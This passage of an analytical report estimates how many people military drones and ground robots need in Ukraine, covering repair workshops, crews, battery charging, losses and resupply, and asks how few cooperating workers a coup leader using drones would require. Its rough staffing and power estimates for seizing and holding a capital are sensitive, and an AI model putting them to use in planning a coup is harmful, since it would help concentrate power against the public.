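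Rivero also describes a smaller workshop, a repair van for two technicians that can operate for two days without outside power. The Lithuanian Riflemen's Union, a state-sponsored paramilitary organisation, developed the van, which costs about $36,000.

Ten to twelve people is a small part of a battalion, which usually has several hundred. Rivero doesn't say how many drones they look after, so we can't calculate the number of technicians per drone, but we can guess at the national total. Kyiv Post reports that Ukraine has dedicated drone units in more than a hundred brigades and close to five hundred battalions and regiments. If only the brigades had a workshop of this size, the country would have roughly 1,000 to 1,200 such specialists. If the battalions and regiments each had one too, it would have 6,000 to 7,200. The higher estimate may be closer, since 112.ua's *Ukraine Establishes Frontline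 Drone Repair Shops in Every Combat Unit* reports that the National Guard alone has a repair laboratory in each of its units.

Military headcounts leave out the manufacturers' staff who give drone crews technical help. Matlack and Gill found that the best manufacturers run telephone support lines day and night and sometimes advise crews during combat.

### Ukrainian and Russian totals

About 80,000 people take part in Ukraine's drone operations in some way, according to official statements that Kyiv Post reported in 2026. The higher estimate of workshop specialists equals only 9 percent of that total. The number of pilots is secret, but pilots and drone commanders who spoke to the newspaper guessed 25,000 to 40,000. That would leave 40,000 to 55,000 other people, or 1.0 to 2.2 for each pilot.

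The Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch, have about 15,000 of these people. They recruit for about two non-flying posts for each pilot's post, which is within that range. In autumn 2025 their commander, Robert Brovdi, began a drive to double the branch to 30,000 pilots, maintenance crew and support staff. About half the vacancies called for skills already used in civilian jobs, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Drone Forces Will Be Double-Trouble for Russia*. The newspaper still gave a total of 15,000 in 2026, so either the drive had made little progress or the figure was out of date.

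The Russian totals are larger, but they come from Ukrainian commanders. Brovdi put Russia's drone personnel at 86,000 at the start of 2026 and 114,000 on 1 May, with a target of 168,000 by the end of the year, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put the total at 101,000 in early April and the target at 165,500, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Plans to Expand Drone Forces to 165,500 by Year-End* (2026). Their numbers are consistent, but both men were arguing for a bigger Ukrainian drone force and had a reason to stress the size of the Russian one. An analyst quoted by Kyiv Independent (2026) says that Russia's attempts to recruit young graduates have largely failed and left it short of pilots. The totals could still be right, because an army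 can fill drone units with people who don't fly.

Headcounts are more useful when compared with the number of flights. Syrskyi said that Ukrainian drone units carry out more than 11,000 combat missions a day, which comes to about seven people for each daily mission. The Unmanned Systems Forces flew over 402,000 sorties in Brovdi's first 100 days in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military* (2025). If they had about 15,000 people then, that is a little under four people for each daily sortie. The branch may be more efficient than ordinary brigades, or it may count a sortie differently from how Syrskyi counts a mission. It also had a central warehouse and needed drivers for its 460 logistics and freight vehicles.

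### The crew of a heavy bomber

Heavy bombers are large drones with several rotors that drop their load and come back. Ukrainska Pravda's *A night with Baba Yaga* (2025) follows four soldiers working with one such drone, a Perun. The crew chief, call sign Korzhyk, flew the drone and dropped the bombs. The navigator, Rodzynka, assisted him and kept in touch with the command post. Hightower, the engineering technician, changed the batteries and checked the blades between flights, and flew a small quadcopter. These three could do one another's jobs.

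The fourth man, Slavko, was a sapper on loan from another unit who prepared and attached the munitions. Under the safety rules, Korzhyk couldn't launch until he saw Slavko standing next to him. If Slavko walked away, the crew would have to break the rules or stop bombing. This gave him some power to obstruct, but only if his commander respected safety procedures, which a coup leader might not.

Other bomber crews have three people. The Unmanned Systems Forces' *Bomber Crew Operations* (2025) introduces the three men who operate one Vampire, a widely used Ukrainian bomber. A crew may not need a separate sapper, since a Ukrainian Ground Forces job advertisement lists arming the drone among a Vampire operator's duties. Ukraine's defence ministry also trains the whole crew to handle explosives, according to Ukrinform's *MoD details training of heavy drone operators*. The crew may need a driver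 as well. In CEPA's *Dragon Drones*, the crew calls one at the end of the mission and runs for the van, because a parked vehicle is an easy target.

A heavy bomber drone therefore needs three or four people at the launch site and often a driver, not counting the workshop, the headquarters or the people who find the targets. In the four-person Perun crew, software might take over the work of the operator and the navigator, but the other two mostly work with their hands.

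### The crew of a ground robot

An officer of Ukraine's 32nd Mechanized Brigade, call sign Witcher, started a ground robot unit with six people and has expanded it into a company. He told RBC-Ukraine (*Steel instead of soldiers*, 2026) that piloting five robots takes ten people. Somebody plans the operation while others steer or watch the screens, and they have to relieve one another because a full route takes 4 to 18 hours.

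His ten people don't include the soldiers who prepare each robot for its first mission. These soldiers cut and raise the chassis, weld on reinforcement, install a satellite terminal and load the software, then test the robot by using it to haul logs out of a forest. The ten also don't appear to include the recovery crews, who drive out to a stuck robot, attach a tow cable, cut off its track and pull it away at speed. Soldiers in another brigade walk several kilometres to reach a robot that has stopped, according to Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*.

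Larger robot units have more specialised staff. The 3rd Assault Brigade has several dozen ground robots, and Kyiv Post visited in November 2025 and found repair shops, training sites and an operations centre. One staff member there watches more than 25 video feeds to help her commander decide where to send the robots. Evacuating one wounded soldier by robot typically requires six or more parts of the brigade to coordinate, including drone teams that scout the route, so counting only the robot's operator would understate the number of people needed.

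Armed robots that stay in one place need fewer operators. Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026) reports that one operator can cover three or four sectors of the front with robots that wait for days and detect movement by themselves. But driving and firing shake bolts loose, so the crew has to inspect the machine after every mission. If a round jams, the gun is usually useless until a person comes to clear it, although engineers have begun fitting some robots with remote reloading.

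Some of this labour exists because the robots are new. The number of Ukrainian units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230 in about six months, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026). Soldiers told the outlet that around 200 models were in use and that units had to modify practically all of them. If the army settled on a few good models, each robot would probably need less preparation, but crews would still have to make repairs, such as refitting tracks that come off in the mud.

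### A large American drone

The MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone the size of a small aeroplane, needs far more people than a Perun. The US Air Force counts staff per combat air patrol, which means keeping one aircraft in the air around the clock. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* reports that one patrol by a Reaper or its older relative, the Predator, takes about 170 people. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that a patrol by the Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance drone, took around 260.

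These figures date from before the U.S. Air Force retired the Predator in 2018, and current ones may be lower. In 2016 the Air Force flew 60 patrols a day, which would take 10,200 people at 170 per patrol. That is consistent with its own description that year of "thousands of Airmen" from more than 30 career fields, including mechanics, intelligence staff and weather forecasters.

Working hours explain part of the gap between 170 people and a Perun crew of four. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled at all times takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours each. On that basis, 170 people means about 40 on duty at any moment. That is still ten times the Perun crew, although the American figure includes mechanics and intelligence staff and the Ukrainian one covers only the launch site.

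Much of the remaining gap probably comes from intelligence work. About 160 of the Global Hawk's 260 people were imagery analysts. Software that did all their work would cut the staff by about 60 percent without replacing any mechanics. Replacing the pilots would save much less. A plotter who relied on Reapers would also need people from many trades, and if the mechanics refused to help, people from other trades, such as weather forecasters, couldn't repair the engines.

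### Taking away the operators

Recruiting by the Unmanned Systems Forces suggests that the branch has two other people for every pilot. If each pilot flies one aircraft at a time, five aircraft in use take fifteen people, five of them pilots. If one operator runs all five aircraft and the other ten people are still needed, the total falls to eleven. Staff per aircraft drops from 3.0 to 2.2, or 27 percent.

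With *n* aircraft per operator, a unit needs 2 + 1/*n* people per aircraft. Going from one aircraft per operator to five saves 0.8 of a person per aircraft, but going from five to twenty saves only another 0.15. With no operators, each aircraft still needs two people.

The result depends heavily on how many non-flying people there are per pilot. The table uses the advertised ratio and the low and high ends of the range for Ukraine as a whole.

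| Non-flying people per pilot | One pilot per aircraft | One operator for five aircraft | No operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 (40% fewer) | 1.0 (50% fewer) |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 (27% fewer) | 2.0 (33% fewer) |
| 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 (25% fewer) | 2.2 (31% fewer) |

The middle row is not a very reliable count of the people who keep aircraft flying, because non-flying posts include headquarters and administrative staff, such as clerks who process leave requests. A plotter could do without many of the clerks. If half the non-flying people were clerks, planners and similar staff, only one person per aircraft would be doing hands-on support, as in the top row.

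The number of advertised posts also isn't the number of actual staff. A unit advertises jobs that it can't fill or expects to become vacant, so a shortage of technicians would make the support crew look larger than it is. Even official staffing targets can be misleading, because a force may not meet them. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the Air Force had too few drone pilots and sensor operators to meet its staffing targets.

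Ignoring the ground work that operators do themselves is an error in the other direction. An advertisement for a *Robotic Systems Operator* in the Ukrainian Ground Forces lists scheduled maintenance, fault reporting and stock tracking among the duties. If an operator spends a third of his time on such jobs, replacing him with software leaves work for 2.3 people per aircraft, not 2.0.

The assumption that "nothing else changes" is the weakest part of the calculation. ArmyInform's *Born to deal death to the enemy* (2025) reports that the Kazhan, another Ukrainian bomber, flies faster than 20 metres a second and has a range of up to 8 kilometres. A trip to the edge of that range and back takes about 13 minutes. While the drone is away, the sapper who attaches its munitions could work on a second drone and perhaps a third. He has no reason to do so now, because each drone comes with its own operator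 and the crew can fly only one bomber at once. If software removed that limit, commanders could share support workers between aircraft, and the number of people per aircraft could fall below 2.0, perhaps to one.

### Compared with infantry

Drone units need few people for the damage they do. The Unmanned Systems Forces had 2.2 percent of Ukraine's military personnel in mid-2025 but hit 36.3 percent of all verified targets that July, by their own figures. That is about 16 times their share of personnel. Molloy (2026), in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, attributes about 80 percent of battlefield casualties to drones.

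But the drone units could do this only because other soldiers were holding the front. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling 2025) describes how Russian soldiers have slipped through gaps in that line in groups of two to five. The number of targets a force can destroy is also a poor guide to whether it could keep people out of a ministry.

Ground robots allow a closer comparison with infantry because they do some of the same jobs. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*, a manufacturer says that carrying 500 kilograms to a position can take up to ten soldiers or one robot. Witcher's figures give a smaller advantage. He equates the more than 500 missions his robots have completed with about 2,500 infantry supply runs, or five per mission. Each robot needs two people to pilot it and others to prepare and recover it, so the saving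 in people is modest. The saving in lives is much larger, since he has lost 38 robots and none of his own soldiers.

Whether robots reduce the number of people needed to guard a position depends on how much the robots move. In an invented example, four machine-gun posts take three soldiers each, or twelve in all. Four robots at Witcher's ratio take eight people to pilot, plus the preparation and recovery crews, so the total may not fall. If one operator can cover all four posts, the robots need three operators working in shifts and a few people to inspect them and clear jams. This second case is plausible, because one of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots held a section of front by itself for 45 days. But the experience of Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, a Ukrainian commander who uses several types of robot, was probably more typical in 2025. "So far, we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced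 risk," he said in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* (2025).

### A force large enough for a coup

Davidson guesses that 10,000 drones could seize a capital. The number of support workers they would need depends on how many are in use at once, because a stored drone needs hardly any support. At two workers per drone in use, flying all 10,000 would take 20,000 people, more than the whole of the Unmanned Systems Forces. If only one in twenty were flying at any time, it would take 1,000.

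We can estimate the staff for a smaller force of heavy drones from the Perun crew. At four people each, a hundred such drones would need 400 people on duty. Without operators and navigators they would need 200, or 100 if each technician and sapper served two drones. Drivers and a workshop or two would add some dozens. These numbers are very rough, and nobody has shown that a hundred heavy drones could take over a capital. By this estimate, a support crew for a coup might number in the hundreds, while a few battalions of infantry would mean one or two thousand soldiers.

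Holding power takes more people than seizing it, because a crew can work almost without rest for only a few days. Keeping a hundred drones available day and night for months would require about 4.2 people for each post if they worked ordinary hours. A ruler who needed 100 to 400 people on duty would therefore have to employ roughly 420 to 1,700. He could halve that by making them work 80 hours a week, but tired technicians make mistakes and may grow resentful.

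These numbers are a problem for the sceptics, whose argument is strongest if the crew is large. If ten to twelve specialists can run the workshop for a drone battalion, a coup force might have only a few dozen technicians with the scarcest skills, such as tracing a fault or rewriting settings. A strike by those technicians could do great damage, but their small number would also make it easier for the ruler to win them over.

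## Charging batteries and supplying power in the field

Small drones and most ground robots run on lithium batteries, so before each mission somebody has to find electricity and charge a pack. In *Best Practices on Operationalizing Battlefield Energy*, McLachlan and Goodson (2025) warned the US Army that a drone team that can't recharge is useless after its first sortie. That is true of drones that come back. An FPV drone destroys its pack when it explodes, so its crew needs a supply of new packs but charges each one only for a single flight.

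### What a pack holds

The energy in a battery pack, in watt-hours, is its voltage multiplied by its capacity in amp-hours. A pack with six cells in series gives 22.2 volts, so if its capacity is 8 amp-hours, it holds about 178 watt-hours, enough to run a 60-watt bulb for nearly three hours. A charger that delivers 8 amps fills it in roughly an hour. Faster charging heats the cells and wears them out sooner, while slower charging keeps the charger in use for longer.

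Ground robots need bigger packs, but battery makers' figures can be hard to interpret. The director of a Ukrainian battery company told Kyiv Post that his newest pack stores 118 amp-hours, weighs about two kilograms and powers a ground robot for a full day. At 22.2 volts, the pack would hold 2.6 kilowatt-hours, or 1,300 watt-hours per kilogram, several times what lithium cells on the market can store. At the 3.7 volts of a single cell, it would hold 0.44 kilowatt-hours, which is plausible for the weight. He may have added up the capacities of the separate cells, or the weight may be wrong. A day's driving therefore takes somewhere between two and fifteen times the energy in a small drone's pack.

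Cold makes it harder to supply power in the field. Temperatures at the front fell to −20°C in the winter of 2026. In *Bitter cold complicates Ukraine's drone defence* (Wojazer and Vermaak, 2026), a soldier in an interceptor drone unit, call sign Ali, said that batteries lost charge faster, though he didn't say by how much, and that cameras and wires iced up. One Ukrainian manufacturer builds heaters into its front-line power units, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine develops frontline power modules designed for extreme conditions*, but the heaters use some of the units' energy.

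Lithium packs can catch fire when punctured, overcharged or short-circuited, and one burning pack can set off the next. The fire risk is a reason to spread packs out and have somebody nearby while they charge. It also complicates supply. BEST Magazine, a battery trade publication, describes sending lithium batteries to Ukraine by air as virtually impossible, so they travel overland from EU countries.

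Charging a drone battery takes little skill, but judging whether a worn one is safe to fly takes more. The Ukrainian Ground Forces' *Battery Technician, UAV Repair Platoon*, a job advertisement for a mechanised brigade, lists among the duties checking batteries for wear, testing whether their voltage stays steady under load, and finding and fixing faults. If this technician walked out, a replacement could have the drones charged by the evening but might miss a battery that would fail in flight.

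### Where the electricity comes from

The commander of a Ukrainian drone battalion says in a report carried by 1619 Education that a drone position needs a generator, a portable power station and a satellite terminal as well as the drones. He adds that one pickup truck isn't enough to set up a position.

A power station is a large battery with sockets, so it has to be recharged. 24 Канал's *Без заряду немає зв'язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news article on military power supply, gives the example of a station holding 2 kilowatt-hours. In theory it can run a 100-watt load for 20 hours, but it empties much faster when soldiers charge drone batteries from it. With 15 percent losses, it would fill nine small-drone packs. Ukraine Aid Manual's *EcoFlow DELTA 2 portable charging station* therefore recommends this popular model only for units that often return somewhere they can recharge it. Solar panels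 help a bit, but they need sun and open space, which crews hiding from drones try to avoid.

Generators produce power wherever there is fuel. But *Powering the Front* (Serowik and Szulczyk, 2026), a US Army paper on Ukraine, points out that the enemy can detect their noise and heat, and that the convoys bringing their fuel are prime targets for artillery and drones. Running a generator for only part of the day reduces the risk. In a 2024 exercise that McLachlan and Goodson describe, battalions of the US 25th Infantry Division connected 30-kilowatt generators to battery modules and ran the generators for just six hours a day. Small teams used radios and drones for 56 to 96 hours on a single module, without a generator or a vehicle.

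The same paper proposes handling charged modules like water cans, with full ones going forward and empty ones coming back. A drone launch point would either get a charged module every day, possibly delivered by another drone, or recharge from a vehicle. Soldiers in the exercise assembled the equipment with minimal instruction and no specialist training. A ruler could therefore replace the people who supply the electricity with almost any soldier he trusted.

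Vehicles can also supply some of the power. A brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division fitted its light trucks with inverters, which convert a vehicle's power to mains voltage, so every squad in effect had its own generator. The brigade's commander still wanted more power and suggested hybrid generators of up to 10 kilowatts, according to Defense One's *Could the Army’s light squad vehicle power battlefield drones?* (2026).

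The Ukrainian company Locker makes a mobile workshop closer to the scale of a whole drone unit. It has four charging cabinets and can charge up to 84 six-cell packs at once, according to Locker's *6S battery charging workshop [MZAK1]*. The trailer described in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys First Mobile Drone Repair Workshops to Frontlines* combines a charging station with soldering and welding equipment.

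Donors pay for some of this equipment. Volunteers gave a Ukrainian drone regiment a batch of generators in November 2026 (Сергієнко, *Енергія для фронту*, 2026), and in January the state fundraising platform UNITED24 announced the purchase of 120 charging hubs for a single unit (*Thanks to Your Support, the Achilles Unit Has Received 120 Charging Hubs*, 2026). A coup leader couldn't count on public donations, but he could buy the same equipment in a shop.

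### A day of 1,000 flights

Suppose a force flies 1,000 small drones a day, each on a 178-watt-hour battery pack. Charging the packs takes 178 kilowatt-hours. If the chargers and cables lose 15 percent of the generator's output, the generator has to supply about 209 kilowatt-hours, which takes a 20-kilowatt generator about ten and a half hours.

Charging batteries also takes labour. If each pack takes five minutes to carry, check, connect and put away, 1,000 packs take about 83 working hours, or one eight-hour shift for about ten people.

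A Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and needs around 2,500, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. A thousand drones a day would therefore meet the needs of twelve brigades. One brigade flying 2,500 a month would need 17 kilowatt-hours from the generator and about seven hours of handling each day, which one person could do.

Locker's workshop can be used to check both sums. At an hour per charge, it would fill 1,000 packs in twelve batches, or twelve hours, and draw about 18 kilowatts. So one workshop and one 20-kilowatt generator could just about meet the day's demand. But five minutes per pack looks too long. Changing 84 packs every hour at that pace would keep seven people busy at once, which is a lot for a mobile workshop. Two people could do it only if they spent less than a minute and a half on each pack.

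The generator may also be too large. The most common portable generators in Ukraine produce 6.5 to 10 kilowatts and run for at least eight hours without stopping, according to BEST Magazine, so a unit would need three or four of them to charge everything in eight hours.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The cold-weather row assumes that each pack loses one-fifth of its usable energy, which is an invented figure, so the force has to charge 1,250 packs instead of 1,000.

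| Assumption | Energy from the generator (kWh) | Hours of running | People handling packs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 209 | 10.4 | 10 |
| 10-kilowatt generator | 209 | 20.9 | 10 |
| 70 percent efficiency | 254 | 12.7 | 10 |
| Packs of 16 amp-hours | 418 | 20.9 | 10 |
| Cold weather | 261 | 13.1 | 13 |
| Two minutes per pack | 209 | 10.4 | 4 |
| Ten minutes per pack | 209 | 10.4 | 21 |

Handling time affects the number of people needed more than any other assumption, and it is also the least certain. But even at ten minutes per pack, only 21 people would be needed. On the starting assumptions, charging one pack for each of the 11,000 missions that Ukraine's drone units fly every day would take about 115 people, out of some 80,000 who work with drones. The real number must be much higher because heavy drones have bigger batteries and the work is spread over hundreds of units, each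 of which needs somebody on hand even when there are only a few packs to charge. A force in one city could charge its packs in a few places and avoid most of that idle time.

### Packs that come back

A one-way force could do all its charging in advance. Charging one small pack for each of Davidson's 10,000 drones would take about 2,100 kilowatt-hours and 833 hours of work, or a little over ten days for ten people. Charged packs age in storage, so the plotters couldn't do this years ahead, but a few weeks would be enough time.

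A one-way force still has to buy battery packs. At roughly a kilogram per pack, 1,000 flights a day use up about a tonne of batteries. The Ukrainian company Stellarion has developed a device that lets an FPV drone save weight by dropping spent batteries in flight, before it reaches its target, according to BlackSeaNews' *В Україні створили дрони, що вміють скидувати відпрацьовані акумулятори* (2026).

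Reusable drones need fewer battery packs but more charging. If each set of batteries takes an hour to recharge, keeping one Kazhan bomber flying 13-minute round trips almost continuously takes six sets, one in the air and five on charge. Someone also has to change the batteries every 15 minutes, as the technician in the Perun crew did between flights. If that person stops, the drone stops flying within minutes, even if the generator still has power.

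Ground robots can belong to either group. NC13, a Ukrainian unit that uses robots only for attacks, sends some of them on one-way missions. Its commander says two such robots can destroy a dugout, a job that would otherwise take up to eight soldiers (Tucha, 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*). Robots that carry supplies or guard a position return to charge, or somebody brings them fresh batteries. An armed robot that waits in one place uses far less energy than one that drives all day, so a ruler's robots guarding a ministry door would need much less charging than robots on patrol.

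Walking robots suit stairs and corridors, which tracked robots handle badly, but most of them use energy even to stand still. If one runs for 90 minutes on a charge, keeping it on patrol around the clock takes 16 battery changes a day, and keeping 100 on patrol takes 1,600. At five minutes each, that is 133 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about 17 people, which is more than the 1,000 drone flights require. Charging docks that the robots could walk to by themselves would remove most of this labour, but the force would need extra robots to cover for the ones that are charging.

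### Plugging into the grid

A force based in a city with mains power does not need generators or fuel convoys, and it needs much less concealment. It still needs people to handle the battery packs.

Spread over 24 hours, 209 kilowatt-hours is a steady 8.7 kilowatts, about what an electric shower draws. In severe frost, Kyiv draws about 2 gigawatts, according to an equipment distributor quoted by the Ukrainian news outlet NikVesti, so the city uses 209 kilowatt-hours in less than half a second. Rationing power wouldn't keep the drones from charging unless grid operators cut off almost everyone else first, so the operators would have to find the building where the packs were charging and disconnect it.

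If they did that, the ruler could start a generator. A diesel generator burns very roughly a third of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the 1,000 flights would need about 70 litres a day, or 2,100 litres a month, which fits in a small tank. A force of 1,000 ground robots with packs at the top of the range, 2.6 kilowatt-hours each, would need about 3,100 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1,000 litres of diesel. That is harder to hide or to store for a year, but a day's supply is a modest load for one fuel lorry.

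The war in Ukraine has tested this severely. Lawfare reports that the country had about 38 gigawatts of generating capacity before 2022 and lost more than half of it to destruction, damage and occupation. Russia significantly weakened the power system but failed to paralyse it, according to OSW, and Ukrainian units kept flying thousands of drone missions a day. Those units had years to collect generators and power stations. Plotters might not have that long, but they could also take equipment from other people. The same distributor told NikVesti that home and business power stations in Ukraine can deliver over 3 gigawatts in total. He sells them, so his figure may be too high, but a few hundred household stations of one kilowatt-hour each would hold enough energy for a day of 1,000 flights.

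Grid workers have more control over the rest of the city than over the drones. Phone masts, water pumps, offices and government computers all depend on the mains, and a ruler can't run all of them from a 20-kilowatt generator. A long blackout would make the country very hard to govern, though it would also leave his opponents cold and unable to call one another. If electricity workers stopped a coup, they would probably do it this way, because the drones could stay charged without the mains.

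## Losses and the flow of replacements

Most drones in Ukraine are better counted as ammunition, like shells, than as equipment, like trucks. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is usually lost even when its attack fails, so a crew that flies twenty today needs about twenty more to fly as many tomorrow. Matlack and Gill (2026) expect Ukraine to produce seven million drones in 2026, or about 19,000 a day.

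An army can only use up machines like this if it has plenty of them. According to The Insider's *Robots in arms*, Alexei Chadayev, head of a Russian research and production centre, admitted that Russian commanders are afraid of losing their expensive ground robots and find it easier to risk a soldier's life. A ruler with a few hundred robots and no factory to replace them might hoard them too.

### What destroys drones

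Published loss figures seldom separate causes. The best figures are for jamming, though they are old. Nieczypor and Matuszak, in *Game of drones*, cite an estimate that jamming neutralised up to 75 percent of all the drones that both sides used in 2024. In October 2025 they wrote that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target. They blamed armour as well as jamming, and the FPV is lost in either case.

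Around the start of 2025, the chief of staff of a Ukrainian assault battalion said that hitting one target took 8 to 10 sorties on average. He was content with that, according to Ukrinform's *No problems with drone supply in Defense Forces*, because an FPV cost only $400 to $500. Official counts from 2026 show many more hits per mission. Ukrainian drone units hit nearly 180,000 confirmed targets in May, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia*, or about 5,800 a day. Syrskyi reported 11,000 missions a day, which makes about one hit for every two missions. Drones have improved since early 2025, but the counting method probably explains part of the difference, since a bomber can hit several targets in one mission.

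Gunfire and interceptors also destroy many drones. Russian units at every level are equipped with jammers, modified infantry weapons and short-range air defences, and their infantry learn to engage drones, according to a RUSI report summarised by Unmanned Airspace. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports RUSI's finding that only about 10 percent of strike drones get through Russian air defences to their targets. Ukrainian drone operators stopped about 4,000 Shaheds, Russia's main long-range attack drone, in May 2026, up 27 percent from April.

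Accidents and defects are the hardest losses to measure. The commander of a robot company in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that it had lost two ground robots in 60 missions, one to an operator's mistake and one to an FPV drone. Soldiers complained to Euromaidan Press about robots whose antennas shook loose and whose radio controls failed when a friendly drone flew nearby. A single loss can also have several causes. Bidochko (2026) notes in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that a broken video link can leave a robot stuck in a crater, where a Russian drone may find it. Different people in the unit could record that loss as jamming, an accident or an enemy strike.

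### How long a ground robot lasts

Ground robots are a better test case than FPV drones because most are meant to return. Ukraine's robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. By October the monthly total was 31,398, according to Farrell (2026), *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Most of these missions were supply runs.

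Estimates of how many missions a robot survives vary widely. The Insider reports that supply robots near Pokrovsk lasted two sorties on average. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026), a commander in the Khartiia corps said that robots near Kupiansk used to last 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four because of FPV drones and mines. The website Robot Today puts the figure at roughly seven to eight trips. Witcher's robot company lost 38 machines in a little over 500 missions, or one every 13 missions. The company in the 92nd Brigade lost one every 30.

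If a robot has the same chance *q* of being lost on every mission, it lasts 1/*q* missions on average. The table converts each estimate into a chance of loss and the number of new robots needed to replace August's losses.

| Estimate | Missions per robot | Chance of loss per mission | Replacements for August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Pokrovsk | 2 | 50% | 12,600 |
| Near Kupiansk, August 2026 | 3.5 | 29% | 7,200 |
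| Robot Today | 7.5 | 13% | 3,350 |
| Witcher's company | 13 | 8% | 1,900 |
| 92nd Brigade, 2025 | 30 | 3% | 840 |

These numbers may be somewhat low, because the military's system logs only successful missions and so omits trips on which a robot is lost on its way out. If the average robot makes 7.5 trips and always fails on the last one, it completes 6.5 missions, and August's total would have used up nearly 3,900 robots.

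Purchase figures help narrow the range of missions a robot might complete before it is lost. Ukraine had contracted over 22,000 ground robots for 2026 by the end of July, nearly double the 2025 total, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026). That makes roughly 34,000 over the two years. Robots completed about 86,000 missions from January to July, so at two missions each, Ukraine would have lost 43,000 of them, more than it had ordered. At 3.5 missions each, it would have lost about 24,600, which also seems too high because manufacturers had yet to deliver much of the 2026 order. Some units buy robots themselves, so this isn't proof, but the national average is probably nearer seven missions than two.

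The orders also roughly match that rate of loss. They average about 3,100 robots a month, while August's missions would require 3,350 replacements if each robot lasted 7.5 missions. Ukraine plans to make at least 50,000 over the whole year, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026*. That is 4,170 a month, almost exactly the number October's missions would require. But Ukraine is also buying robots for units that never had any, so not all of the new ones can be replacements. Either robots last longer than 7.5 missions on average, or some units are not getting enough of them.

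The highest loss rates come from a few hard-pressed brigades. According to Bidochko, the head of the robot manufacturer Tencore said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day, or 60 to 150 a month. The Insider reports that 67 Ukrainian units completed 2,900 missions with ground robots in November 2025, an average of 43 each. That brigade's monthly robot losses were therefore higher than the number of missions the average unit completed in a month.

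Published counts don't establish how many ground robots are lost. Two websites that count losses from photographs and videos had found 207 destroyed Ukrainian ground robots by 1 April 2026, The Insider reports, although Ukraine's robots completed more than 24,000 missions in the first three months of that year. Ukraine says that it hit over 4,000 Russian robots in 2026, but its General Staff's count since 2022 stood at 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Ukraine also says that these losses force Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs. A ruler who turned to robots because he couldn't trust his soldiers would find it harder to send soldiers instead.

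### From the factory to the launch site

A replacement usually starts with an order from the unit that needs it. Since June 2025, Ukrainian brigades have been able to order FPV drones directly from selected manufacturers on DOT-Chain Defence, a state marketplace. Nieczypor and Matuszak explain that certification rules from December 2024 had slowed purchases. The procurement agency still signs the contracts, pays the manufacturers and oversees delivery. In the first half of 2026 it signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026).

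Ground robots have been slower to arrive. Euromaidan Press reports that by mid-May 2026, units had ordered over 3,000 through the marketplace and received over 1,000. Syrskyi admitted in June that supply and procurement problems had held the robots back all year.

After delivery, a robot goes to a unit's workshop for the usual modifications. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* follows one called Tarhan from a Khartiia workshop, where the team works around the clock with no days off. Mechanics loaded Tarhan onto a trailer behind a pickup and covered it with a tarpaulin. After an hour's drive, the pickup collected a sergeant with the call sign Demon, and soldiers loaded the robot with ammunition, water, energy drinks and cigarettes. At the launch site they worked quickly in case a Russian drone was watching, and Demon rang the operator to say the robot was ready. A minute later, it rolled off the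 trailer towards the front at about eight kilometres an hour.

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. Almost everyone else in this chain can also do the same job again the next day. A robot unit therefore loses machines quickly while its people gain experience. A ruler can order more robots, but he can't order a new crew that already has that experience, such as knowing which antennas shake loose.

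Spare parts can be harder to get than whole robots. The maker of the Ravlyk, a heavy ground robot, told Euromaidan Press that units beg it to include a second battery in the standard package, because buying one separately requires more layers of military approval than buying a new robot. The company replaces broken wheels at its own expense so that the repair takes a week instead of a month. Some units strip wrecks for parts, and even drones that are beyond repair can supply them. The Insider reports that the 93rd Brigade has fitted ground robots with towing gear and forks so that they can drag other robots home and pick up fallen bomber drones.

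Munitions travel separately from the drones until they are near the launch site, where a spotter or sapper attaches them. An FPV drone uses one munition per flight. A bomber needs a new load for each flight, so reusing it reduces the number of aircraft needed, but not the number of bombs. Supplying crews under fire is difficult, and in summer 2025 Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone branch, called for ground robots to become the main way of bringing munitions and drones to their positions. When enough of those robots are lost on the way, the drone crews run short of both.

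A ruler holding a city would find resupply easier. Trucks could deliver munitions by road, and armed robots use machine-gun ammunition that any army already stocks. If he mostly wanted to watch and frighten people, he would use very few munitions of any kind, and his munitions specialists would have few chances to obstruct him.

### Points for hits

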